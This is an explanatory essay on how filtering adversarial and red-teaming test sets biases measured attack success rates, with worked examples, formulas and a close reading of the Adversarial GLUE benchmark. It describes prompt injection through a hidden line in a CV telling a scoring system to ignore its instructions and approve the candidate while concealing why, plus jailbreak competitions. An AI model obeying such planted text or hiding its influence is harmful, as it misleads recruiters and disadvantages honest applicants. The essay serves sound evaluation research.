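# Selection effects when people keep only high-quality adversarial examples

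## What does it mean to keep only convincing attacks?

A selection effect is a distortion in what a sample seems to show, caused by how people gathered it. Test sets of attacks on AI systems can suffer from it. The people who build these sets usually start with far more attempts than they need and discard those that look invalid, clumsy or unsuccessful. Other people then test an AI system on the remaining attacks and use the share that succeed to measure how vulnerable the system is. How much that number misleads them, and in which direction, depends on what the builders discarded and what the people using the number wanted to know.

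An adversarial example is an input that somebody has made or chosen to cause an AI system, or a person judging its output, to err. In the standard illustration, as given in *Adversarial Examples* (2018), an image classifier labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after somebody adds a pattern too faint for a human eye to notice. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes such changes as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations", and much of the early research kept to small changes to images. The term has since widened. For Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, what matters is that an adversary supplied the input, whether or not it is subtle.

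Red-teaming is the organised search for such failures. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines AI red-teaming as a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in a system, often using adversarial methods. For example, an airline might ask ten employees to spend an afternoon trying to get its booking chatbot to promise a refund the airline does not offer. The name comes from the military. The US armed forces had "red teams" standing in for the Soviet Union as early as the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024).

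In a prompt injection attack, someone places text in material that an AI system reads in order to change the system's behavior. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter whose AI system scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This can work because a language model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one run of text, with no enforced boundary between them.

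### The life of one attack

Suppose a red-teaming competition includes a CV-scoring system of this kind. One possible attack is a hidden line disguised as a note from the recruiter's own HR department, saying that the candidate has already passed screening. The attack can drop out at any of seven points before it becomes a long-lived benchmark item.

Before an attack can be kept, somebody has to think of it. Feffer and colleagues reviewed six public red-teaming exercises and found that testers with little time kept returning to the risk areas where attacks came easily, so harder areas may not have been tested at all. Of the seven losses, this one is the hardest to correct for afterwards, because an attack that nobody thought of leaves no record.

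Next, a contestant has to try the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition where each try was a "chat". The contestant sent the attack and saw how the AI agent responded, but no judge looked at the exchange. If the CV system ignores the fake HR note, the contestant will probably reword it or move on to something else. In that competition, submitting an attack for judging was a separate step that contestants took only after seeing the response, so they had already filtered the entries by whether they thought the attack had worked.

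For most scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues used two automated judges to decide whether an attack succeeded. One checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. The other scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 against written criteria, which always included concealment, with a pass mark of 7. The fake HR note therefore fails if the system advances the candidate but tells the recruiter that it did so because of a note in the CV.

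An attack that passes an initial check may still face a second review. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) built the Agent Red Teaming benchmark by running a stricter AI judge over the submissions to an earlier competition, then sampling up to five "high-quality" attacks for each combination of model and target behaviour. Because of this cap, a behaviour that contestants triggered in hundreds of ways ends up with the same number of entries as one they triggered in five.

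Publication removes more attacks. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises and found that the organisers shared specific examples of the testers' findings in only three, and the full set of attacks in only one. Security is an obvious reason to withhold attacks, and it can leave the published set weaker than the full one. The attack strings that Dziemian and colleagues released publicly had beaten Qwen, an open-weight model, but had then failed against every closed model in the competition. The companies and two government institutes received the more dangerous material.

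Last, other researchers have to keep using the attack, sometimes for years. In that time developers may train their models against it, so an attack that was strong when a reviewer approved it can be weak by the time it counts toward a safety score. Dziemian and colleagues complain that existing static benchmarks still include outdated attacks on old generations of models.

The candidate pool is all the attempts the builders choose from, including failures. The curated set is the attempts they keep. Each attempt has a keep probability, the chance that it survives the filtering. When attempts that work well have a higher keep probability than attempts that work badly, the success rate is higher in the curated set than in the pool, and a short formula gives the difference.

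### Valid, successful and convincing

People who build sets of adversarial examples often say they kept the "high-quality" attacks. This term conflates three properties that an attack can have in any combination.

An attack is valid if people agree on the right answer to it. Suppose an attacker swaps a few words in a favourable film review, and a classifier then labels it unfavourable. If human readers still find the review favourable, the classifier has made a mistake. If the new words have made the review unfavourable, the classifier is right. An attack is successful if it beat some system, and convincing if it looks real to a person.

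Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested whether successful attacks are also valid and convincing. They ran nine word-swapping attacks on classifiers that sort film and business reviews into positive and negative, and kept only the texts that changed a classifier's answer. They showed samples to 378 people, who gave 28.14% of the altered texts a different label from the original and identified 60.3% as computer-altered. The first figure somewhat overstates the damage, because the same readers also disagreed with the official label on about 11% of the unaltered reviews. Readers agreed with the original label on 87.5% of the texts from one attack but only 55.4% from two others, which is close to what guessing would produce. The classifiers are long out of date, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for current systems. They do show that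 filtering only for success lets through many texts that are neither valid nor convincing.

Some attackers don't need to convince anyone. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and crops or re-films the picture so that copyright software does not recognise it. The result looks terrible, but the viewers want the pirate to succeed and will tolerate it. By contrast, an attacker who plays a hidden command to a voice assistant while its owner is in the room may need the audio to sound innocent. Whether a test should require convincing attacks therefore depends on whether a person could stop the attack, and on what that person sees. In the CV case, the recruiter may see only the system's summary and never the hidden line, so a concealment rule like the one in the competition tests whether the output is convincing.

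An attack can also look successful but achieve little. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to comply with a request that it should refuse. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) quotes a practitioner who said that jailbreaks "aren't always as harmful as they seem", because a model may answer a dangerous question with instructions that are wrong.

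Evaluators have decent reasons for filtering on each property. A validity filter, which keeps an example only if people agree that its intended label or meaning is intact, helps keep the benchmark's labels correct. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-read ten prompts that an earlier jailbreak study had counted as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities. They judged that answering one would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly harmless. If a model answers either of the harmless prompts, the benchmark records a successful attack even though the model has done nothing wrong.

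A success filter, which keeps an example only if it defeated some system, mostly saves money. An organiser of one competition told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that the competition had produced more than two million chats and that hiring people to read them all was not feasible. Engineers also have nothing to fix when an attack fails.

Keeping only convincing attacks is useful for demonstrating a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues note that much red-teaming works as an "existence proof", where a single example establishes that a failure can happen. A realistic example will persuade a sceptical manager where a garbled one would not, and the number of failed attempts doesn't matter for that purpose. Problems arise when somebody later counts the demonstrations and treats the result as a rate.

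### How practitioners choose their datasets

Few studies examine who makes these decisions and why. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who work with red-teaming datasets for language models. Twelve had created their own datasets and ten had reused existing ones. Those who reused a dataset often did so because it was available at the time, or because earlier papers had used it and they wanted a fair comparison. They adopted the original builders' categories of harm along with the prompts, and rarely questioned those categories afterwards.

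Many participants then filtered again. One used OpenAI's moderation tool to pick adversarial prompts out of existing conversations, and kept only those that had drawn a harmful response according to Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. This success filter depended on Meta's definition of harm. Another deleted 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, because he disagreed with the labels, so this validity filter relied on one person's judgment. A team writing prompts about social stigmas kept the ones that seemed reasonable to its own members and to people living in the United States. Each of these decisions is defensible, but a researcher who downloads the finished dataset may have no way to know about them.

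The sample was mostly academic, with 15 PhD students among the 22 participants and only three people from industry. The interviewers sent their first invitations to the people behind the most downloaded and most cited work. The findings therefore describe popular public datasets better than testing inside AI companies. Interviews also cannot measure how much this filtering changed published numbers.

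### Average risk and worst-case risk

The candidate pool and the curated set may both differ from the deployed attacks, which are the attacks that real adversaries use against a system, each counted as often as they use it. Competition entrants have prizes to win and time to practise. The contestants Dziemian and colleagues recruited could also read the whole conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which an outsider would normally have to find out.

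Average risk is the expected success rate over deployed attacks. Worst-case risk is the success rate of the strongest attack possible within a stated budget. The two can differ widely. Suppose that 98 of every 100 doctored CVs carry a crude line that works 1% of the time, and the other two carry a polished note that works 60% of the time. Average risk is then 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.60, or about 2.2%. Worst-case risk, for an applicant who gets one try, is 60%. Testing on a curated set containing only polished notes gives 60%, which is correct for the worst case but about 27 times the average risk.

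The comparison depends heavily on allowing only one try. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%, of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. An applicant who could resubmit the crude CV that often would have a better chance than one who submitted the polished note once. A worst-case figure therefore means little without a threat model, which states who attacks and with what aims, knowledge, access and budget.

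An attack success rate also needs a stated denominator. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, the usual figure for jailbreaks is the share of goals that attackers reached, however many tries each goal took. Dziemian and colleagues instead divided successes by attempts. They describe their results as an upper bound on the vulnerability of agents to single-turn attacks, which is reasonable given how much the contestants knew but doubtful given their mixed skill. The attempts include those of beginners and everyone's first drafts, so an expert with a finished attack could do much better than the overall rate.

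No test observes the worst case directly. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) frames the strict question as whether any adversarial example exists that leads to an undesirable output, and notes that current attackers may miss one for lack of time or information. According to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025), most research on language models only looks for jailbreaks that somebody can find in reasonable time and use. A curated set therefore gives a lower bound on worst-case risk. Discarding weak attempts almost always changes the average, but it leaves the lower bound unchanged as long as the strongest attempt is kept. The public release of the Qwen attacks does not meet that condition, because the organisers held back the attacks that worked on the closed models.

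## How does selection change a measured success rate?

Suppose companies that use AI to score CVs receive 1,000 doctored ones, and a team collects them all to build a test set. 900 of the attacks are crude, such as a hidden line that says only "approve this candidate". The other 100 are polished, such as the fake note from HR. Reviewers keep 5% of the crude attacks and 80% of the polished ones. That leaves 125 attacks, 45 crude and 80 polished, so the share of polished attacks has risen from 10% to 64%.

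The team then runs the attacks against three CV-scoring systems. All the figures are hypothetical.

| System | Success rate of crude attacks | Success rate of polished attacks | True rate, all 1,000 attacks | Curated rate, 125 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 20% | 2.9% | 13.2% |
| B | 5% | 8% | 5.3% | 6.9% |
| C | 10% | 2% | 9.2% | 4.9% |

Against system A, 9 crude attacks and 20 polished ones succeed, which is 29 in 1,000. In the curated set, 16.45 of 125 attacks are expected to succeed, or 13.2%, and almost all of those are polished. If the team published 13.2% as system A's average risk, it would overstate that risk by a factor of about 4.5. It would overstate B's risk slightly and report only about half of C's.

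The reviewers selected for polish without seeing how any system responded. This was enough to change the results because polish is related to success.

A system like C could arise if its developers trained it on published attacks that were mostly polished, or gave it an input filter that catches fluent instructions but misses misspelt ones.

### The covariance formula

Here x is a single attack, and p(x) is the share of deployed attacks that x makes up. These shares have to come from the threat model. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a success rate estimates a quantity in some population, and that evaluators can't say what they are estimating until they specify that population. In the CV example, the population is the 1,000 attacks.

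Let Y be 1 if an attack succeeds when the team tests it and 0 if it fails. E[ ] means the average over deployed attacks, so E[Y] is the average risk. Reviewers keep attack x with probability s(x), so E[s] is the share of attacks they keep, which is 0.125 here.

An attack's share of the curated set depends on how common it was to begin with and on how likely reviewers were to keep it. Multiplying the two and dividing by E[s], so that the shares add up to 1, gives:

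share of x in the curated set = p(x)s(x) / E[s]

The success rate in the curated set is the average of Y using these new shares:

curated rate = E[sY] / E[s]

The covariance of s and Y is E[sY] − E[s]E[Y]. It is positive if the attacks that reviewers prefer succeed more often than average, negative if they succeed less often, and zero if the reviewers' preferences have no linear relationship with success. Subtracting the true rate, E[Y], from the curated rate gives the bias:

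curated rate − true rate = Cov(s, Y) / E[s]

For system A, E[sY] is 0.01645 and E[s]E[Y] is 0.125 × 0.029, or 0.003625, so the covariance is 0.012825. Dividing that by 0.125 gives 0.1026, the 10.3-percentage-point gap between 2.9% and 13.2%. The same calculation gives +1.6 points for B and −4.3 points for C.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives the same expression for surveys, where the filter is each person's decision whether to respond. Meng describes it as a small variation on a result that Hartley and Ross used in 1954 to study ratio estimates. Meng's version uses a record of who responded instead of probabilities, so it is an exact algebraic identity that requires no assumptions about why people responded.

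With only two kinds of attack, the bias equals the change in the polished share multiplied by the difference between the polished and crude success rates. For system A that is 0.54 × 0.19, which again comes to 0.1026. The first factor is 0.54 for all three systems because they all face the same curated set. The second factor varies by system and is negative for C. Knowing how the reviewers select attacks is therefore not enough to tell whether a system's curated rate is too high or too low.

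The bias arises because reviewers are 16 times as likely to keep a polished attack as a crude one, not from strictness alone. If they had kept 2.5% of the crude attacks and 40% of the polished ones, they would have thrown away 60 polished attacks instead of 20, but the curated rates would be the same because the covariance and E[s] would both halve.

The formula also covers attacks that nobody building the dataset thought of. If real adversaries use them, they belong in p(x) with a keep probability of zero, so they contribute to the true rate but not to the curated one.

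### When the ranking reverses

Selection can bias success rates enough to change which system looks safest, which matters because people often use benchmarks to choose between systems. In the CV example, the true order from safest to least safe is A, B, C, but the curated set reverses it.

Much weaker selection than this can put A and B in the wrong order. If w is the polished share of the test set, the attack success rate is 0.01 + 0.19w against system A and 0.05 + 0.03w against system B. The two rates are equal when w is 25%. Polished attacks start at 10%, so w reaches 25% when reviewers are three times as likely to keep a polished attack as a crude one. With any stronger preference, B looks safer than A.

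Some rankings are unaffected. If one system resists both crude and polished attacks better than another, it will have the lower attack success rate in any mixture of the two, provided that both systems face the same mixture. The problem in the example arises because the systems have different weaknesses.

A system that does better on every type of example can still have a worse overall success rate if the systems are tested on different mixtures. This is Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research* reproduces data on two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded more often for both small stones (93.1% against 86.7%) and large ones (73.0% against 68.8%). Over all patients it succeeded less often (78.0% against 82.6%), because 263 of the 350 open-surgery patients had large stones, compared with 80 of the 350 who had the other treatment. Comparing success rates that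 two AI companies publish on their own curated sets can mislead in the same way, because the company with stricter reviewers may report the worse rate for the better system.

### Attacks that succeeded by luck

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an attack can work once and fail the next time. A 20% success rate for 100 polished attacks could therefore mean that 20 of them always work and the other 80 never do, or that each one works one time in five. The reviewers in the CV example would produce the same bias in both cases, but a success filter would produce a different bias in each.

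Suppose each attack has its own fixed chance of success on every try. The team runs all 1,000 attacks once against system A and keeps the ones that work. It can expect to keep 29, of which 9 are crude and 20 polished. Their success rate so far is 100%, because the team discarded every attack that failed. When the team runs them again, each crude attack still has a 1% chance of working and each polished one 20%, so the expected number of successes is 9 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.20 = 4.09 out of 29. The expected success rate on the second run is therefore 14.1%, down from 100%, even though system A is unchanged.

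This is regression to the mean. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, whenever two paired measurements are not perfectly correlated, an extreme first measurement will on average be paired with a less extreme second one. In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature*, Galton found this in the heights of 930 adult children and their parents. The children of unusually tall or short parents were on average only two-thirds as far from the typical height as their parents were.

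Galton also read the table in the other direction. The parents of an unusually tall man were, on average, only one-third as far above the typical height as he was. Since a son's height can't affect his parents', the pattern can't be decay over time. The same check works for attacks. If the team selected the attacks that worked on the second run and checked their results on the first, it would again expect 14.1%. A team that saw only the fall from 100% to 14.1% might well attribute it to a security update.

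The covariance formula gives the size of the fall. Write q for an attack's chance of success on each try. When the team keeps whatever works once, q is also the keep probability, so the formula becomes:

rerun rate = E[q] + Var(q) / E[q]

Var(q) is the variance of q, which measures how much the attacks differ in strength. For system A the two terms are 2.9% and 11.2%. Keeping only successful attacks therefore selected for stronger ones, which is why the rerun rate is still nearly five times the true rate. The rerun rate would fall to 2.9% if every attack had the same chance of success, because the variance would be zero, and it would stay at 100% if every attack either always worked or never did.

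The mean that an attack returns to depends on the group it is compared with. *Scientific Misunderstanding*, a reply to the essay on illusions of understanding, makes this point about the expected change for an individual. Among the 29 attacks, a crude one should fall to 1% and a polished one to 20%. The 14.1% figure is an average over both kinds, so it is too high for the crude attacks and too low for the polished ones.

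Giving each attack more tries makes the set larger and weaker. If the team runs each attack up to ten times and keeps it if it works at least once, it would expect to keep about 175 attacks, including 86 crude ones, and the rerun rate would drop to 10.7%. Requiring two successes in a row instead would raise the rerun rate to 19.6%, but the team would expect to keep only about four of the original 1,000 attacks.

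Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests with no jailbreak wording to Llama 2 7B Chat, an old Meta model, and collected 50 replies to each at a setting that makes the output very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. Chu and colleagues, who wrote the requests, had reported 31% from a single reply to each. The two teams used different judges and probably different settings, so the extra replies don't explain the whole gap. Still, someone who saved one successful exchange per request could fill a benchmark with "attacks" that contain no attack technique.

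### Correlations that reviewers create

Engineers also use curated sets to learn what makes an attack work, and selection can mislead them even if they never calculate an overall success rate. When reviewers choose examples based on two traits, they can create a correlation between those traits that was absent from the original pool. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, after Berkson's 1946 paper *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*.

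*Healthcare utilization is a collider* gives a simple medical example. In this made-up case, gout and rheumatoid arthritis are unrelated, and a class of students looks for a link between them. Half the class reads the charts of 10,000 randomly selected patients and correctly finds no link. The other half reads only rheumatology clinic charts and concludes that gout may protect people from rheumatoid arthritis. Either disease can bring a patient to the clinic, so a patient there who doesn't have one is more likely to have the other.

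In another example, a pool of 1,000 attacks contains 200 that are convincing and 800 that are not. Exactly 20% of each group succeed, so being convincing makes no difference to whether an attack succeeds. The pool therefore has 40 attacks that are both convincing and successful, 160 that are only convincing, 160 that are only successful, and 640 that are neither. Reviewers keep any attack that is convincing or successful, because either trait makes it worth studying.

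They keep 360 attacks. Of the 200 convincing ones, 40 succeed, which is still 20%. All 160 unconvincing ones succeed, because success was the only reason to keep them. This creates a trade-off between looking natural and getting results that exists only in the curated set. An engineer who studies this set will conclude that attackers face that trade-off, and may decide to spend the security budget on detecting gibberish.

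A different rule can produce the opposite illusion. Suppose the reviewers keep every attack that is both convincing and successful, 10% of those that are only one of the two, and 5% of those that are neither. They keep 56 convincing attacks, of which 40 succeed (71%), and 48 unconvincing ones, of which 16 succeed (33%), so convincing attacks appear about twice as likely to succeed.

*Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) describes when selection creates a correlation between two traits that are unrelated in the population. If each trait multiplies the chance of selection by a fixed amount, regardless of the other trait, they remain unrelated in the sample. If having both traits multiplies the chance by more than the product of those two amounts, the correlation in the sample is positive, and if it multiplies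 the chance by less, the correlation is negative.

Griffith and colleagues also describe a real case in which the direction of an association seems to have changed with the selection. An analysis of a British symptom-tracking app found that people taking ACE inhibitors, a type of blood-pressure drug, were twice as likely to report a COVID-19 infection based on their symptoms. Among users who had taken a COVID-19 test, the drugs appeared mildly protective. They say the simplest explanation is that the two groups contained different kinds of people.

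### Why a larger curated set doesn't help

Suppose the team in the CV example collects 100,000 attacks instead of 1,000, in the same proportions, and the reviewers apply the same standards. They keep 12,500, but the expected curated rates are still 13.2%, 6.9% and 4.9%, because neither the covariance nor the average keep probability depends on the number of attacks. For the same reason, the 14.1% rerun rate and the false trade-off between looking natural and working would not change either.

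The larger set makes the wrong estimate look more precise. With 125 attacks, the usual 95% confidence interval for system B runs from about 2.5% to 11.4%, which includes the true rate of 5.3%. With 12,500 attacks, the interval narrows to about 6.5% to 7.4% and excludes the true rate. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

To show what the error does depend on, Meng rewrites the covariance formula as a product of three factors:

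error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that ends up in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, and ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation between ending up in the sample and the outcome. The same 125 attacks give a ρ of about 0.23 for system A, 0.03 for system B and −0.06 for system C, so whether a curated set is good or bad depends on the system and the question.

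Even a very small correlation can make a large sample much less accurate. Using a large survey from the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated that ρ was about −0.005 for people reporting that they would vote for Donald Trump. With a correlation of that size, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, are only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. The correlations in the CV example are larger, as one would expect when people select on purpose. By the same measure, the curated set estimates system A's average risk less accurately than three randomly chosen attacks would, however many attacks the team collects. For system B, it can never be more accurate than about 190 randomly chosen attacks.

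According to *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review of methods for nonrandom samples, ρ is the only one of the three factors that an analyst can control. A team building a test set can control it by making the keep probabilities more equal. If the reviewers kept half of the crude attacks instead of 5%, system A's curated rate would be 3.9%, only one percentage point above the true rate. The improvement would come from the change in standards, not from the larger set.

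*Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021) disputes the use of the data defect correlation as a general measure of data quality. The paper defends a large COVID-19 survey that other researchers had criticised using this measure. It argues that the measure is suited only to estimating a single figure for a whole population and does not account for measurement error.

Both objections matter for attacks. A team looking for the strongest attack isn't estimating an average, and Meng acknowledges that nobody has settled how to define the measure when the target is a maximum. Meng also limits the formula to data whose recorded values are trustworthy, but the judges who score attacks make mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each fail against exactly half of all attacks. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, but it overcounts failures for one system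 and undercounts them for the other, so their measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. A team that removed all selection bias could still rank one system below the other only because of the judge's errors.

The team also cannot work out ρ from the curated set alone. Every attack in it survived the filtering, so the team cannot directly compare the attacks reviewers kept with those they rejected. Meng could calculate ρ for the 2016 survey only because the election later supplied the true vote shares. No similar event will reveal the true success rate of the attacks, so a team that wants to audit the rejected attempts or reweight the ones it kept needs to save the rejects, or at least a random sample of them.

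## What happens when people discard examples they judge invalid?

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, released a test set of attacks on language models and reported how much they removed at each stage of building it. Readers can use those figures to separate filtering for validity from filtering for other reasons. The scores are dated because they come from BERT, RoBERTa and other models of that generation, but later benchmarks have copied the method and repeated the paper's best-known number.

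### The Adversarial GLUE pipeline

Wang and colleagues used five language tasks from the GLUE collection. In SST-2, a model classifies a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. In MNLI, it predicts whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. RTE and QNLI also test inference, and in QQP the model predicts whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing.

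Automated attacks altered sentences from these tasks until a model changed its answer. TextBugger adds typos, such as "fo01ish" for "foolish". TextFooler swaps important words for near-synonyms, and T3 uses the sentence's syntax tree to guide its changes. The attacks targeted BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models.

Wang and colleagues first used an automatic filter that kept an attack found against one of the three targets only if it also fooled the other two. A second automatic filter removed word-swapping attacks that changed more than 15% of the words, and kept only the rewritten sentences with the highest similarity scores to the originals. Five crowd workers who had passed a test on unaltered examples then labelled each remaining example. Wang and colleagues kept an example if at least four of the five gave it the original label.

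The table gives attack success rates before and after all this filtering. The average covers eight attack methods.

| Task | Average, raw → curated | TextFooler | TextBugger | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 63.48% → 6.47% | 95.38% → 8.97% | 88.08% → 8.85% | 97.69% → 10.45% |
| MNLI | 65.51% → 3.77% | 61.50% → 1.55% | 69.35% → 8.94% | 91.23% → 3.41% |
| RTE | 71.39% → 6.85% | 75.67% → 8.14% | 85.89% → 10.03% | 92.39% → 7.05% |
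| QNLI | 64.25% → 3.87% | 67.03% → 2.87% | 82.54% → 5.87% | 96.41% → 7.59% |
| QQP | 42.28% → 1.99% | 48.59% → 1.74% | 57.92% → 5.87% | 48.20% → 1.47% |

Filtering changed which attack looked strongest. On MNLI, T3 beat TextBugger by 22 percentage points before filtering and lost to it by more than five afterwards. This is likely because people can understand a sentence despite typos like TextBugger's, so they still agree on what it means.

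Both figures in each cell are percentages of the sentences that the target model labelled correctly before the attack. A curated rate of 6.47% therefore means that about six in every hundred of those sentences yielded an attack that worked and survived the filters. The success rate on the finished set is a different figure, which would be 100% for the three models used in the selection because every surviving attack had fooled all of them.

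### Who removed the 90%?

The abstract of *Adversarial GLUE* describes around 90% of the attacks as "either changing the original semantic meanings or misleading human annotators as well". People never saw most of the attacks, so this figure is not the share that they examined and rejected. Cao, Sun and colleagues (2024) repeated the figure in *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* when they built a similar benchmark for Tibetan.

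Wang and colleagues put the share that the automatic filters removed at around 60–80%. Their detailed breakdown for the five word-level attacks, averaged by task, is a little higher. It shows where each 100 successful attacks went:

| Task | Failed to transfer | Changed too much | Annotators split | Annotators chose another label | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5 | 16.0 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 10.4 |
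| MNLI | 41.4 | 39.4 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| RTE | 56.0 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| QNLI | 63.6 | 18.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| QQP | 50.7 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 5.0 |

People removed between 10 and 14 of every 100 examples. The transfer filter alone removed between 41 and 64, but failing to transfer doesn't indicate whether an attack is valid. For example, a typo that fools BERT but not RoBERTa may still be readable.

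Of the examples that reached them, people rejected 53% to 71% as invalid, depending on the task. That range can't be applied to the whole pool, because the transfer filter probably let through a disproportionate number of invalid examples. If a word swap really does turn a favourable review into an unfavourable one, any competent model will change its answer, and the "attack" will transfer to all three models.

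Some examples would also have been rejected without being attacked. When Wang and colleagues tested their qualified workers on 100 unaltered examples from each task, the workers' majority vote disagreed with the official label on 5% of the SST-2 examples and 15% of the MNLI examples. The rule for keeping attacks was stricter than a majority vote, so it would have rejected at least about 15% of unaltered MNLI examples.

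Human judges accept far more of the examples from some other attacks. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) took reading-comprehension questions based on Wikipedia passages and replaced each passage with a later version changed by a Wikipedia editor, instead of using an attack algorithm. Of 210 edited passages that had caused at least one model to fail, people judged that 86% still supported the right answer. *EST-PRM* (2026) attacked models that grade mathematical reasoning step by step. It altered solutions in ways designed to leave the answer intact, and kept 4,687 of 5,000 altered solutions. In *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026), an attacker gives a moderation model a plausible argument for the wrong verdict, and human checkers accepted more than 97.6% of the generated arguments.

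These acceptance rates are not comparable because the checkers were answering different questions. They do show that an evaluator can't assume the share of invalid examples will match that of an earlier benchmark. The most informative studies also have people label the originals. *Q-FAKER* (2025) asked four people to label 50 pairs of original and attacked texts from each of two datasets. Their accuracy was 84% on the originals and 82% on the attacked versions in one dataset, and 97% and 94% in the other. Without the 84% for comparison, the 82% would look like evidence that nearly a fifth of the attacks were invalid.

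### ELECTRA's fall from 93.16 to 41.69

*Adversarial GLUE* also reports scores for ELECTRA, a language model that played no part in the selection. ELECTRA averaged 93.16 on ordinary GLUE and 41.69 on the adversarial version. On the adversarial RTE task, which has only two possible answers, it scored 23%, while random guessing would have scored about 50%.

Most of the test set consists of examples that had already fooled three other models trained on the same tasks. ELECTRA tends to make similar mistakes, so selecting on those models' errors also indirectly selected on its own. In the bias formula, the keep probability has a strong positive covariance with success against ELECTRA. ELECTRA's score of 41.69 therefore doesn't show that attacks succeed against it more than half the time. The raw success rates cover only the three models under attack, so there is no figure for ELECTRA on the unfiltered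 pool to compare with this score.

The mixture of attacks is also artificial. Wang and colleagues didn't filter about a third of the 4,978 test examples, because they considered them valid by design or because people had already checked them. These include sentences that people wrote to fool a model. They also sampled from these sources so that each attack method contributed a similar number of examples. That is sensible for diagnosing weaknesses, but it doesn't reflect how often people use each method.

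Wu and colleagues provide the comparison that is missing for ELECTRA. When they replaced the passages in one dataset with edited versions, DistilBERT, a small model of the same era, lost 0.6% of its score. They then searched edits from the same source for those that caused the most errors in models of this type, and built a harder set from them. DistilBERT lost 32% on that set. GPT-4o, a much stronger model from 2024 that had no role in the selection, lost 7.8% on it and 6.2% on a second set built the same way.

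Scores for more recent models depend just as heavily on which adversarial examples they face. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 correctly answered only 19% of adversarially altered news questions with six answer options, while Grok 4 answered 70% correctly. Leading models got more than 90% right when the questions were well formed. But in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), GPT-5.1 averaged 98.9% accuracy over eight rounds of adversarial follow-up messages. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are closely related, and the 80-point difference between their scores is due far more to the tests than to any improvement in the model.

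### The case for a validity filter

Wang and colleagues argue that unreliable labels make models look less robust than they are. They cite an earlier estimate that as few as 65.5% of the examples from one kind of attack are valid. A model that always gave the right answer would score 65.5% on such a set, while a model that ignored the altered words and repeated the original label would score 100%. Invalid examples can therefore reward a model for keeping its original answer when the meaning has changed.

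Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of object, such as horses and trucks. In the standard attack, the attacker may shift each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 255. Their best model misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 attacked images, an accuracy of 73.71%.

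Three members of the team and GPT-4 then tried to classify those 2,629 images. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four got it right, or if one person got it right with high confidence. By this rule, 727 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the model and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, so the attack had apparently turned a picture of one thing into a picture of another. Removing the invalid images raised the model's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, so the attack success rate fell from 26.3% to 20.5%.

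That correction could only raise the model's accuracy, because the team reviewed the images the model got wrong and assumed that the 7,371 it got right were all valid. If 5% of those were also invalid and the team had removed them too, accuracy would have been 78.6%. The difference is small, but a validity filter that examines only failures always biases accuracy upward. Having members of the research team rate the images is also a risk, although they published some of the images as a quiz so that others could check.

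Attacks on chatbots raise the same problem, because somebody has to decide whether the chatbot's answer was really harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that an automated judge had marked as harmful. The researchers then multiplied each attack's reported success rate by the share of its "successes" that people confirmed. In one comparison, this moved the Best-of-N attack from the highest success rate to the lowest. Best-of-N can make up to 10,000 attempts per request, looking for one that the judge will count as harmful, so it has many chances to find one of the judge's mistakes.

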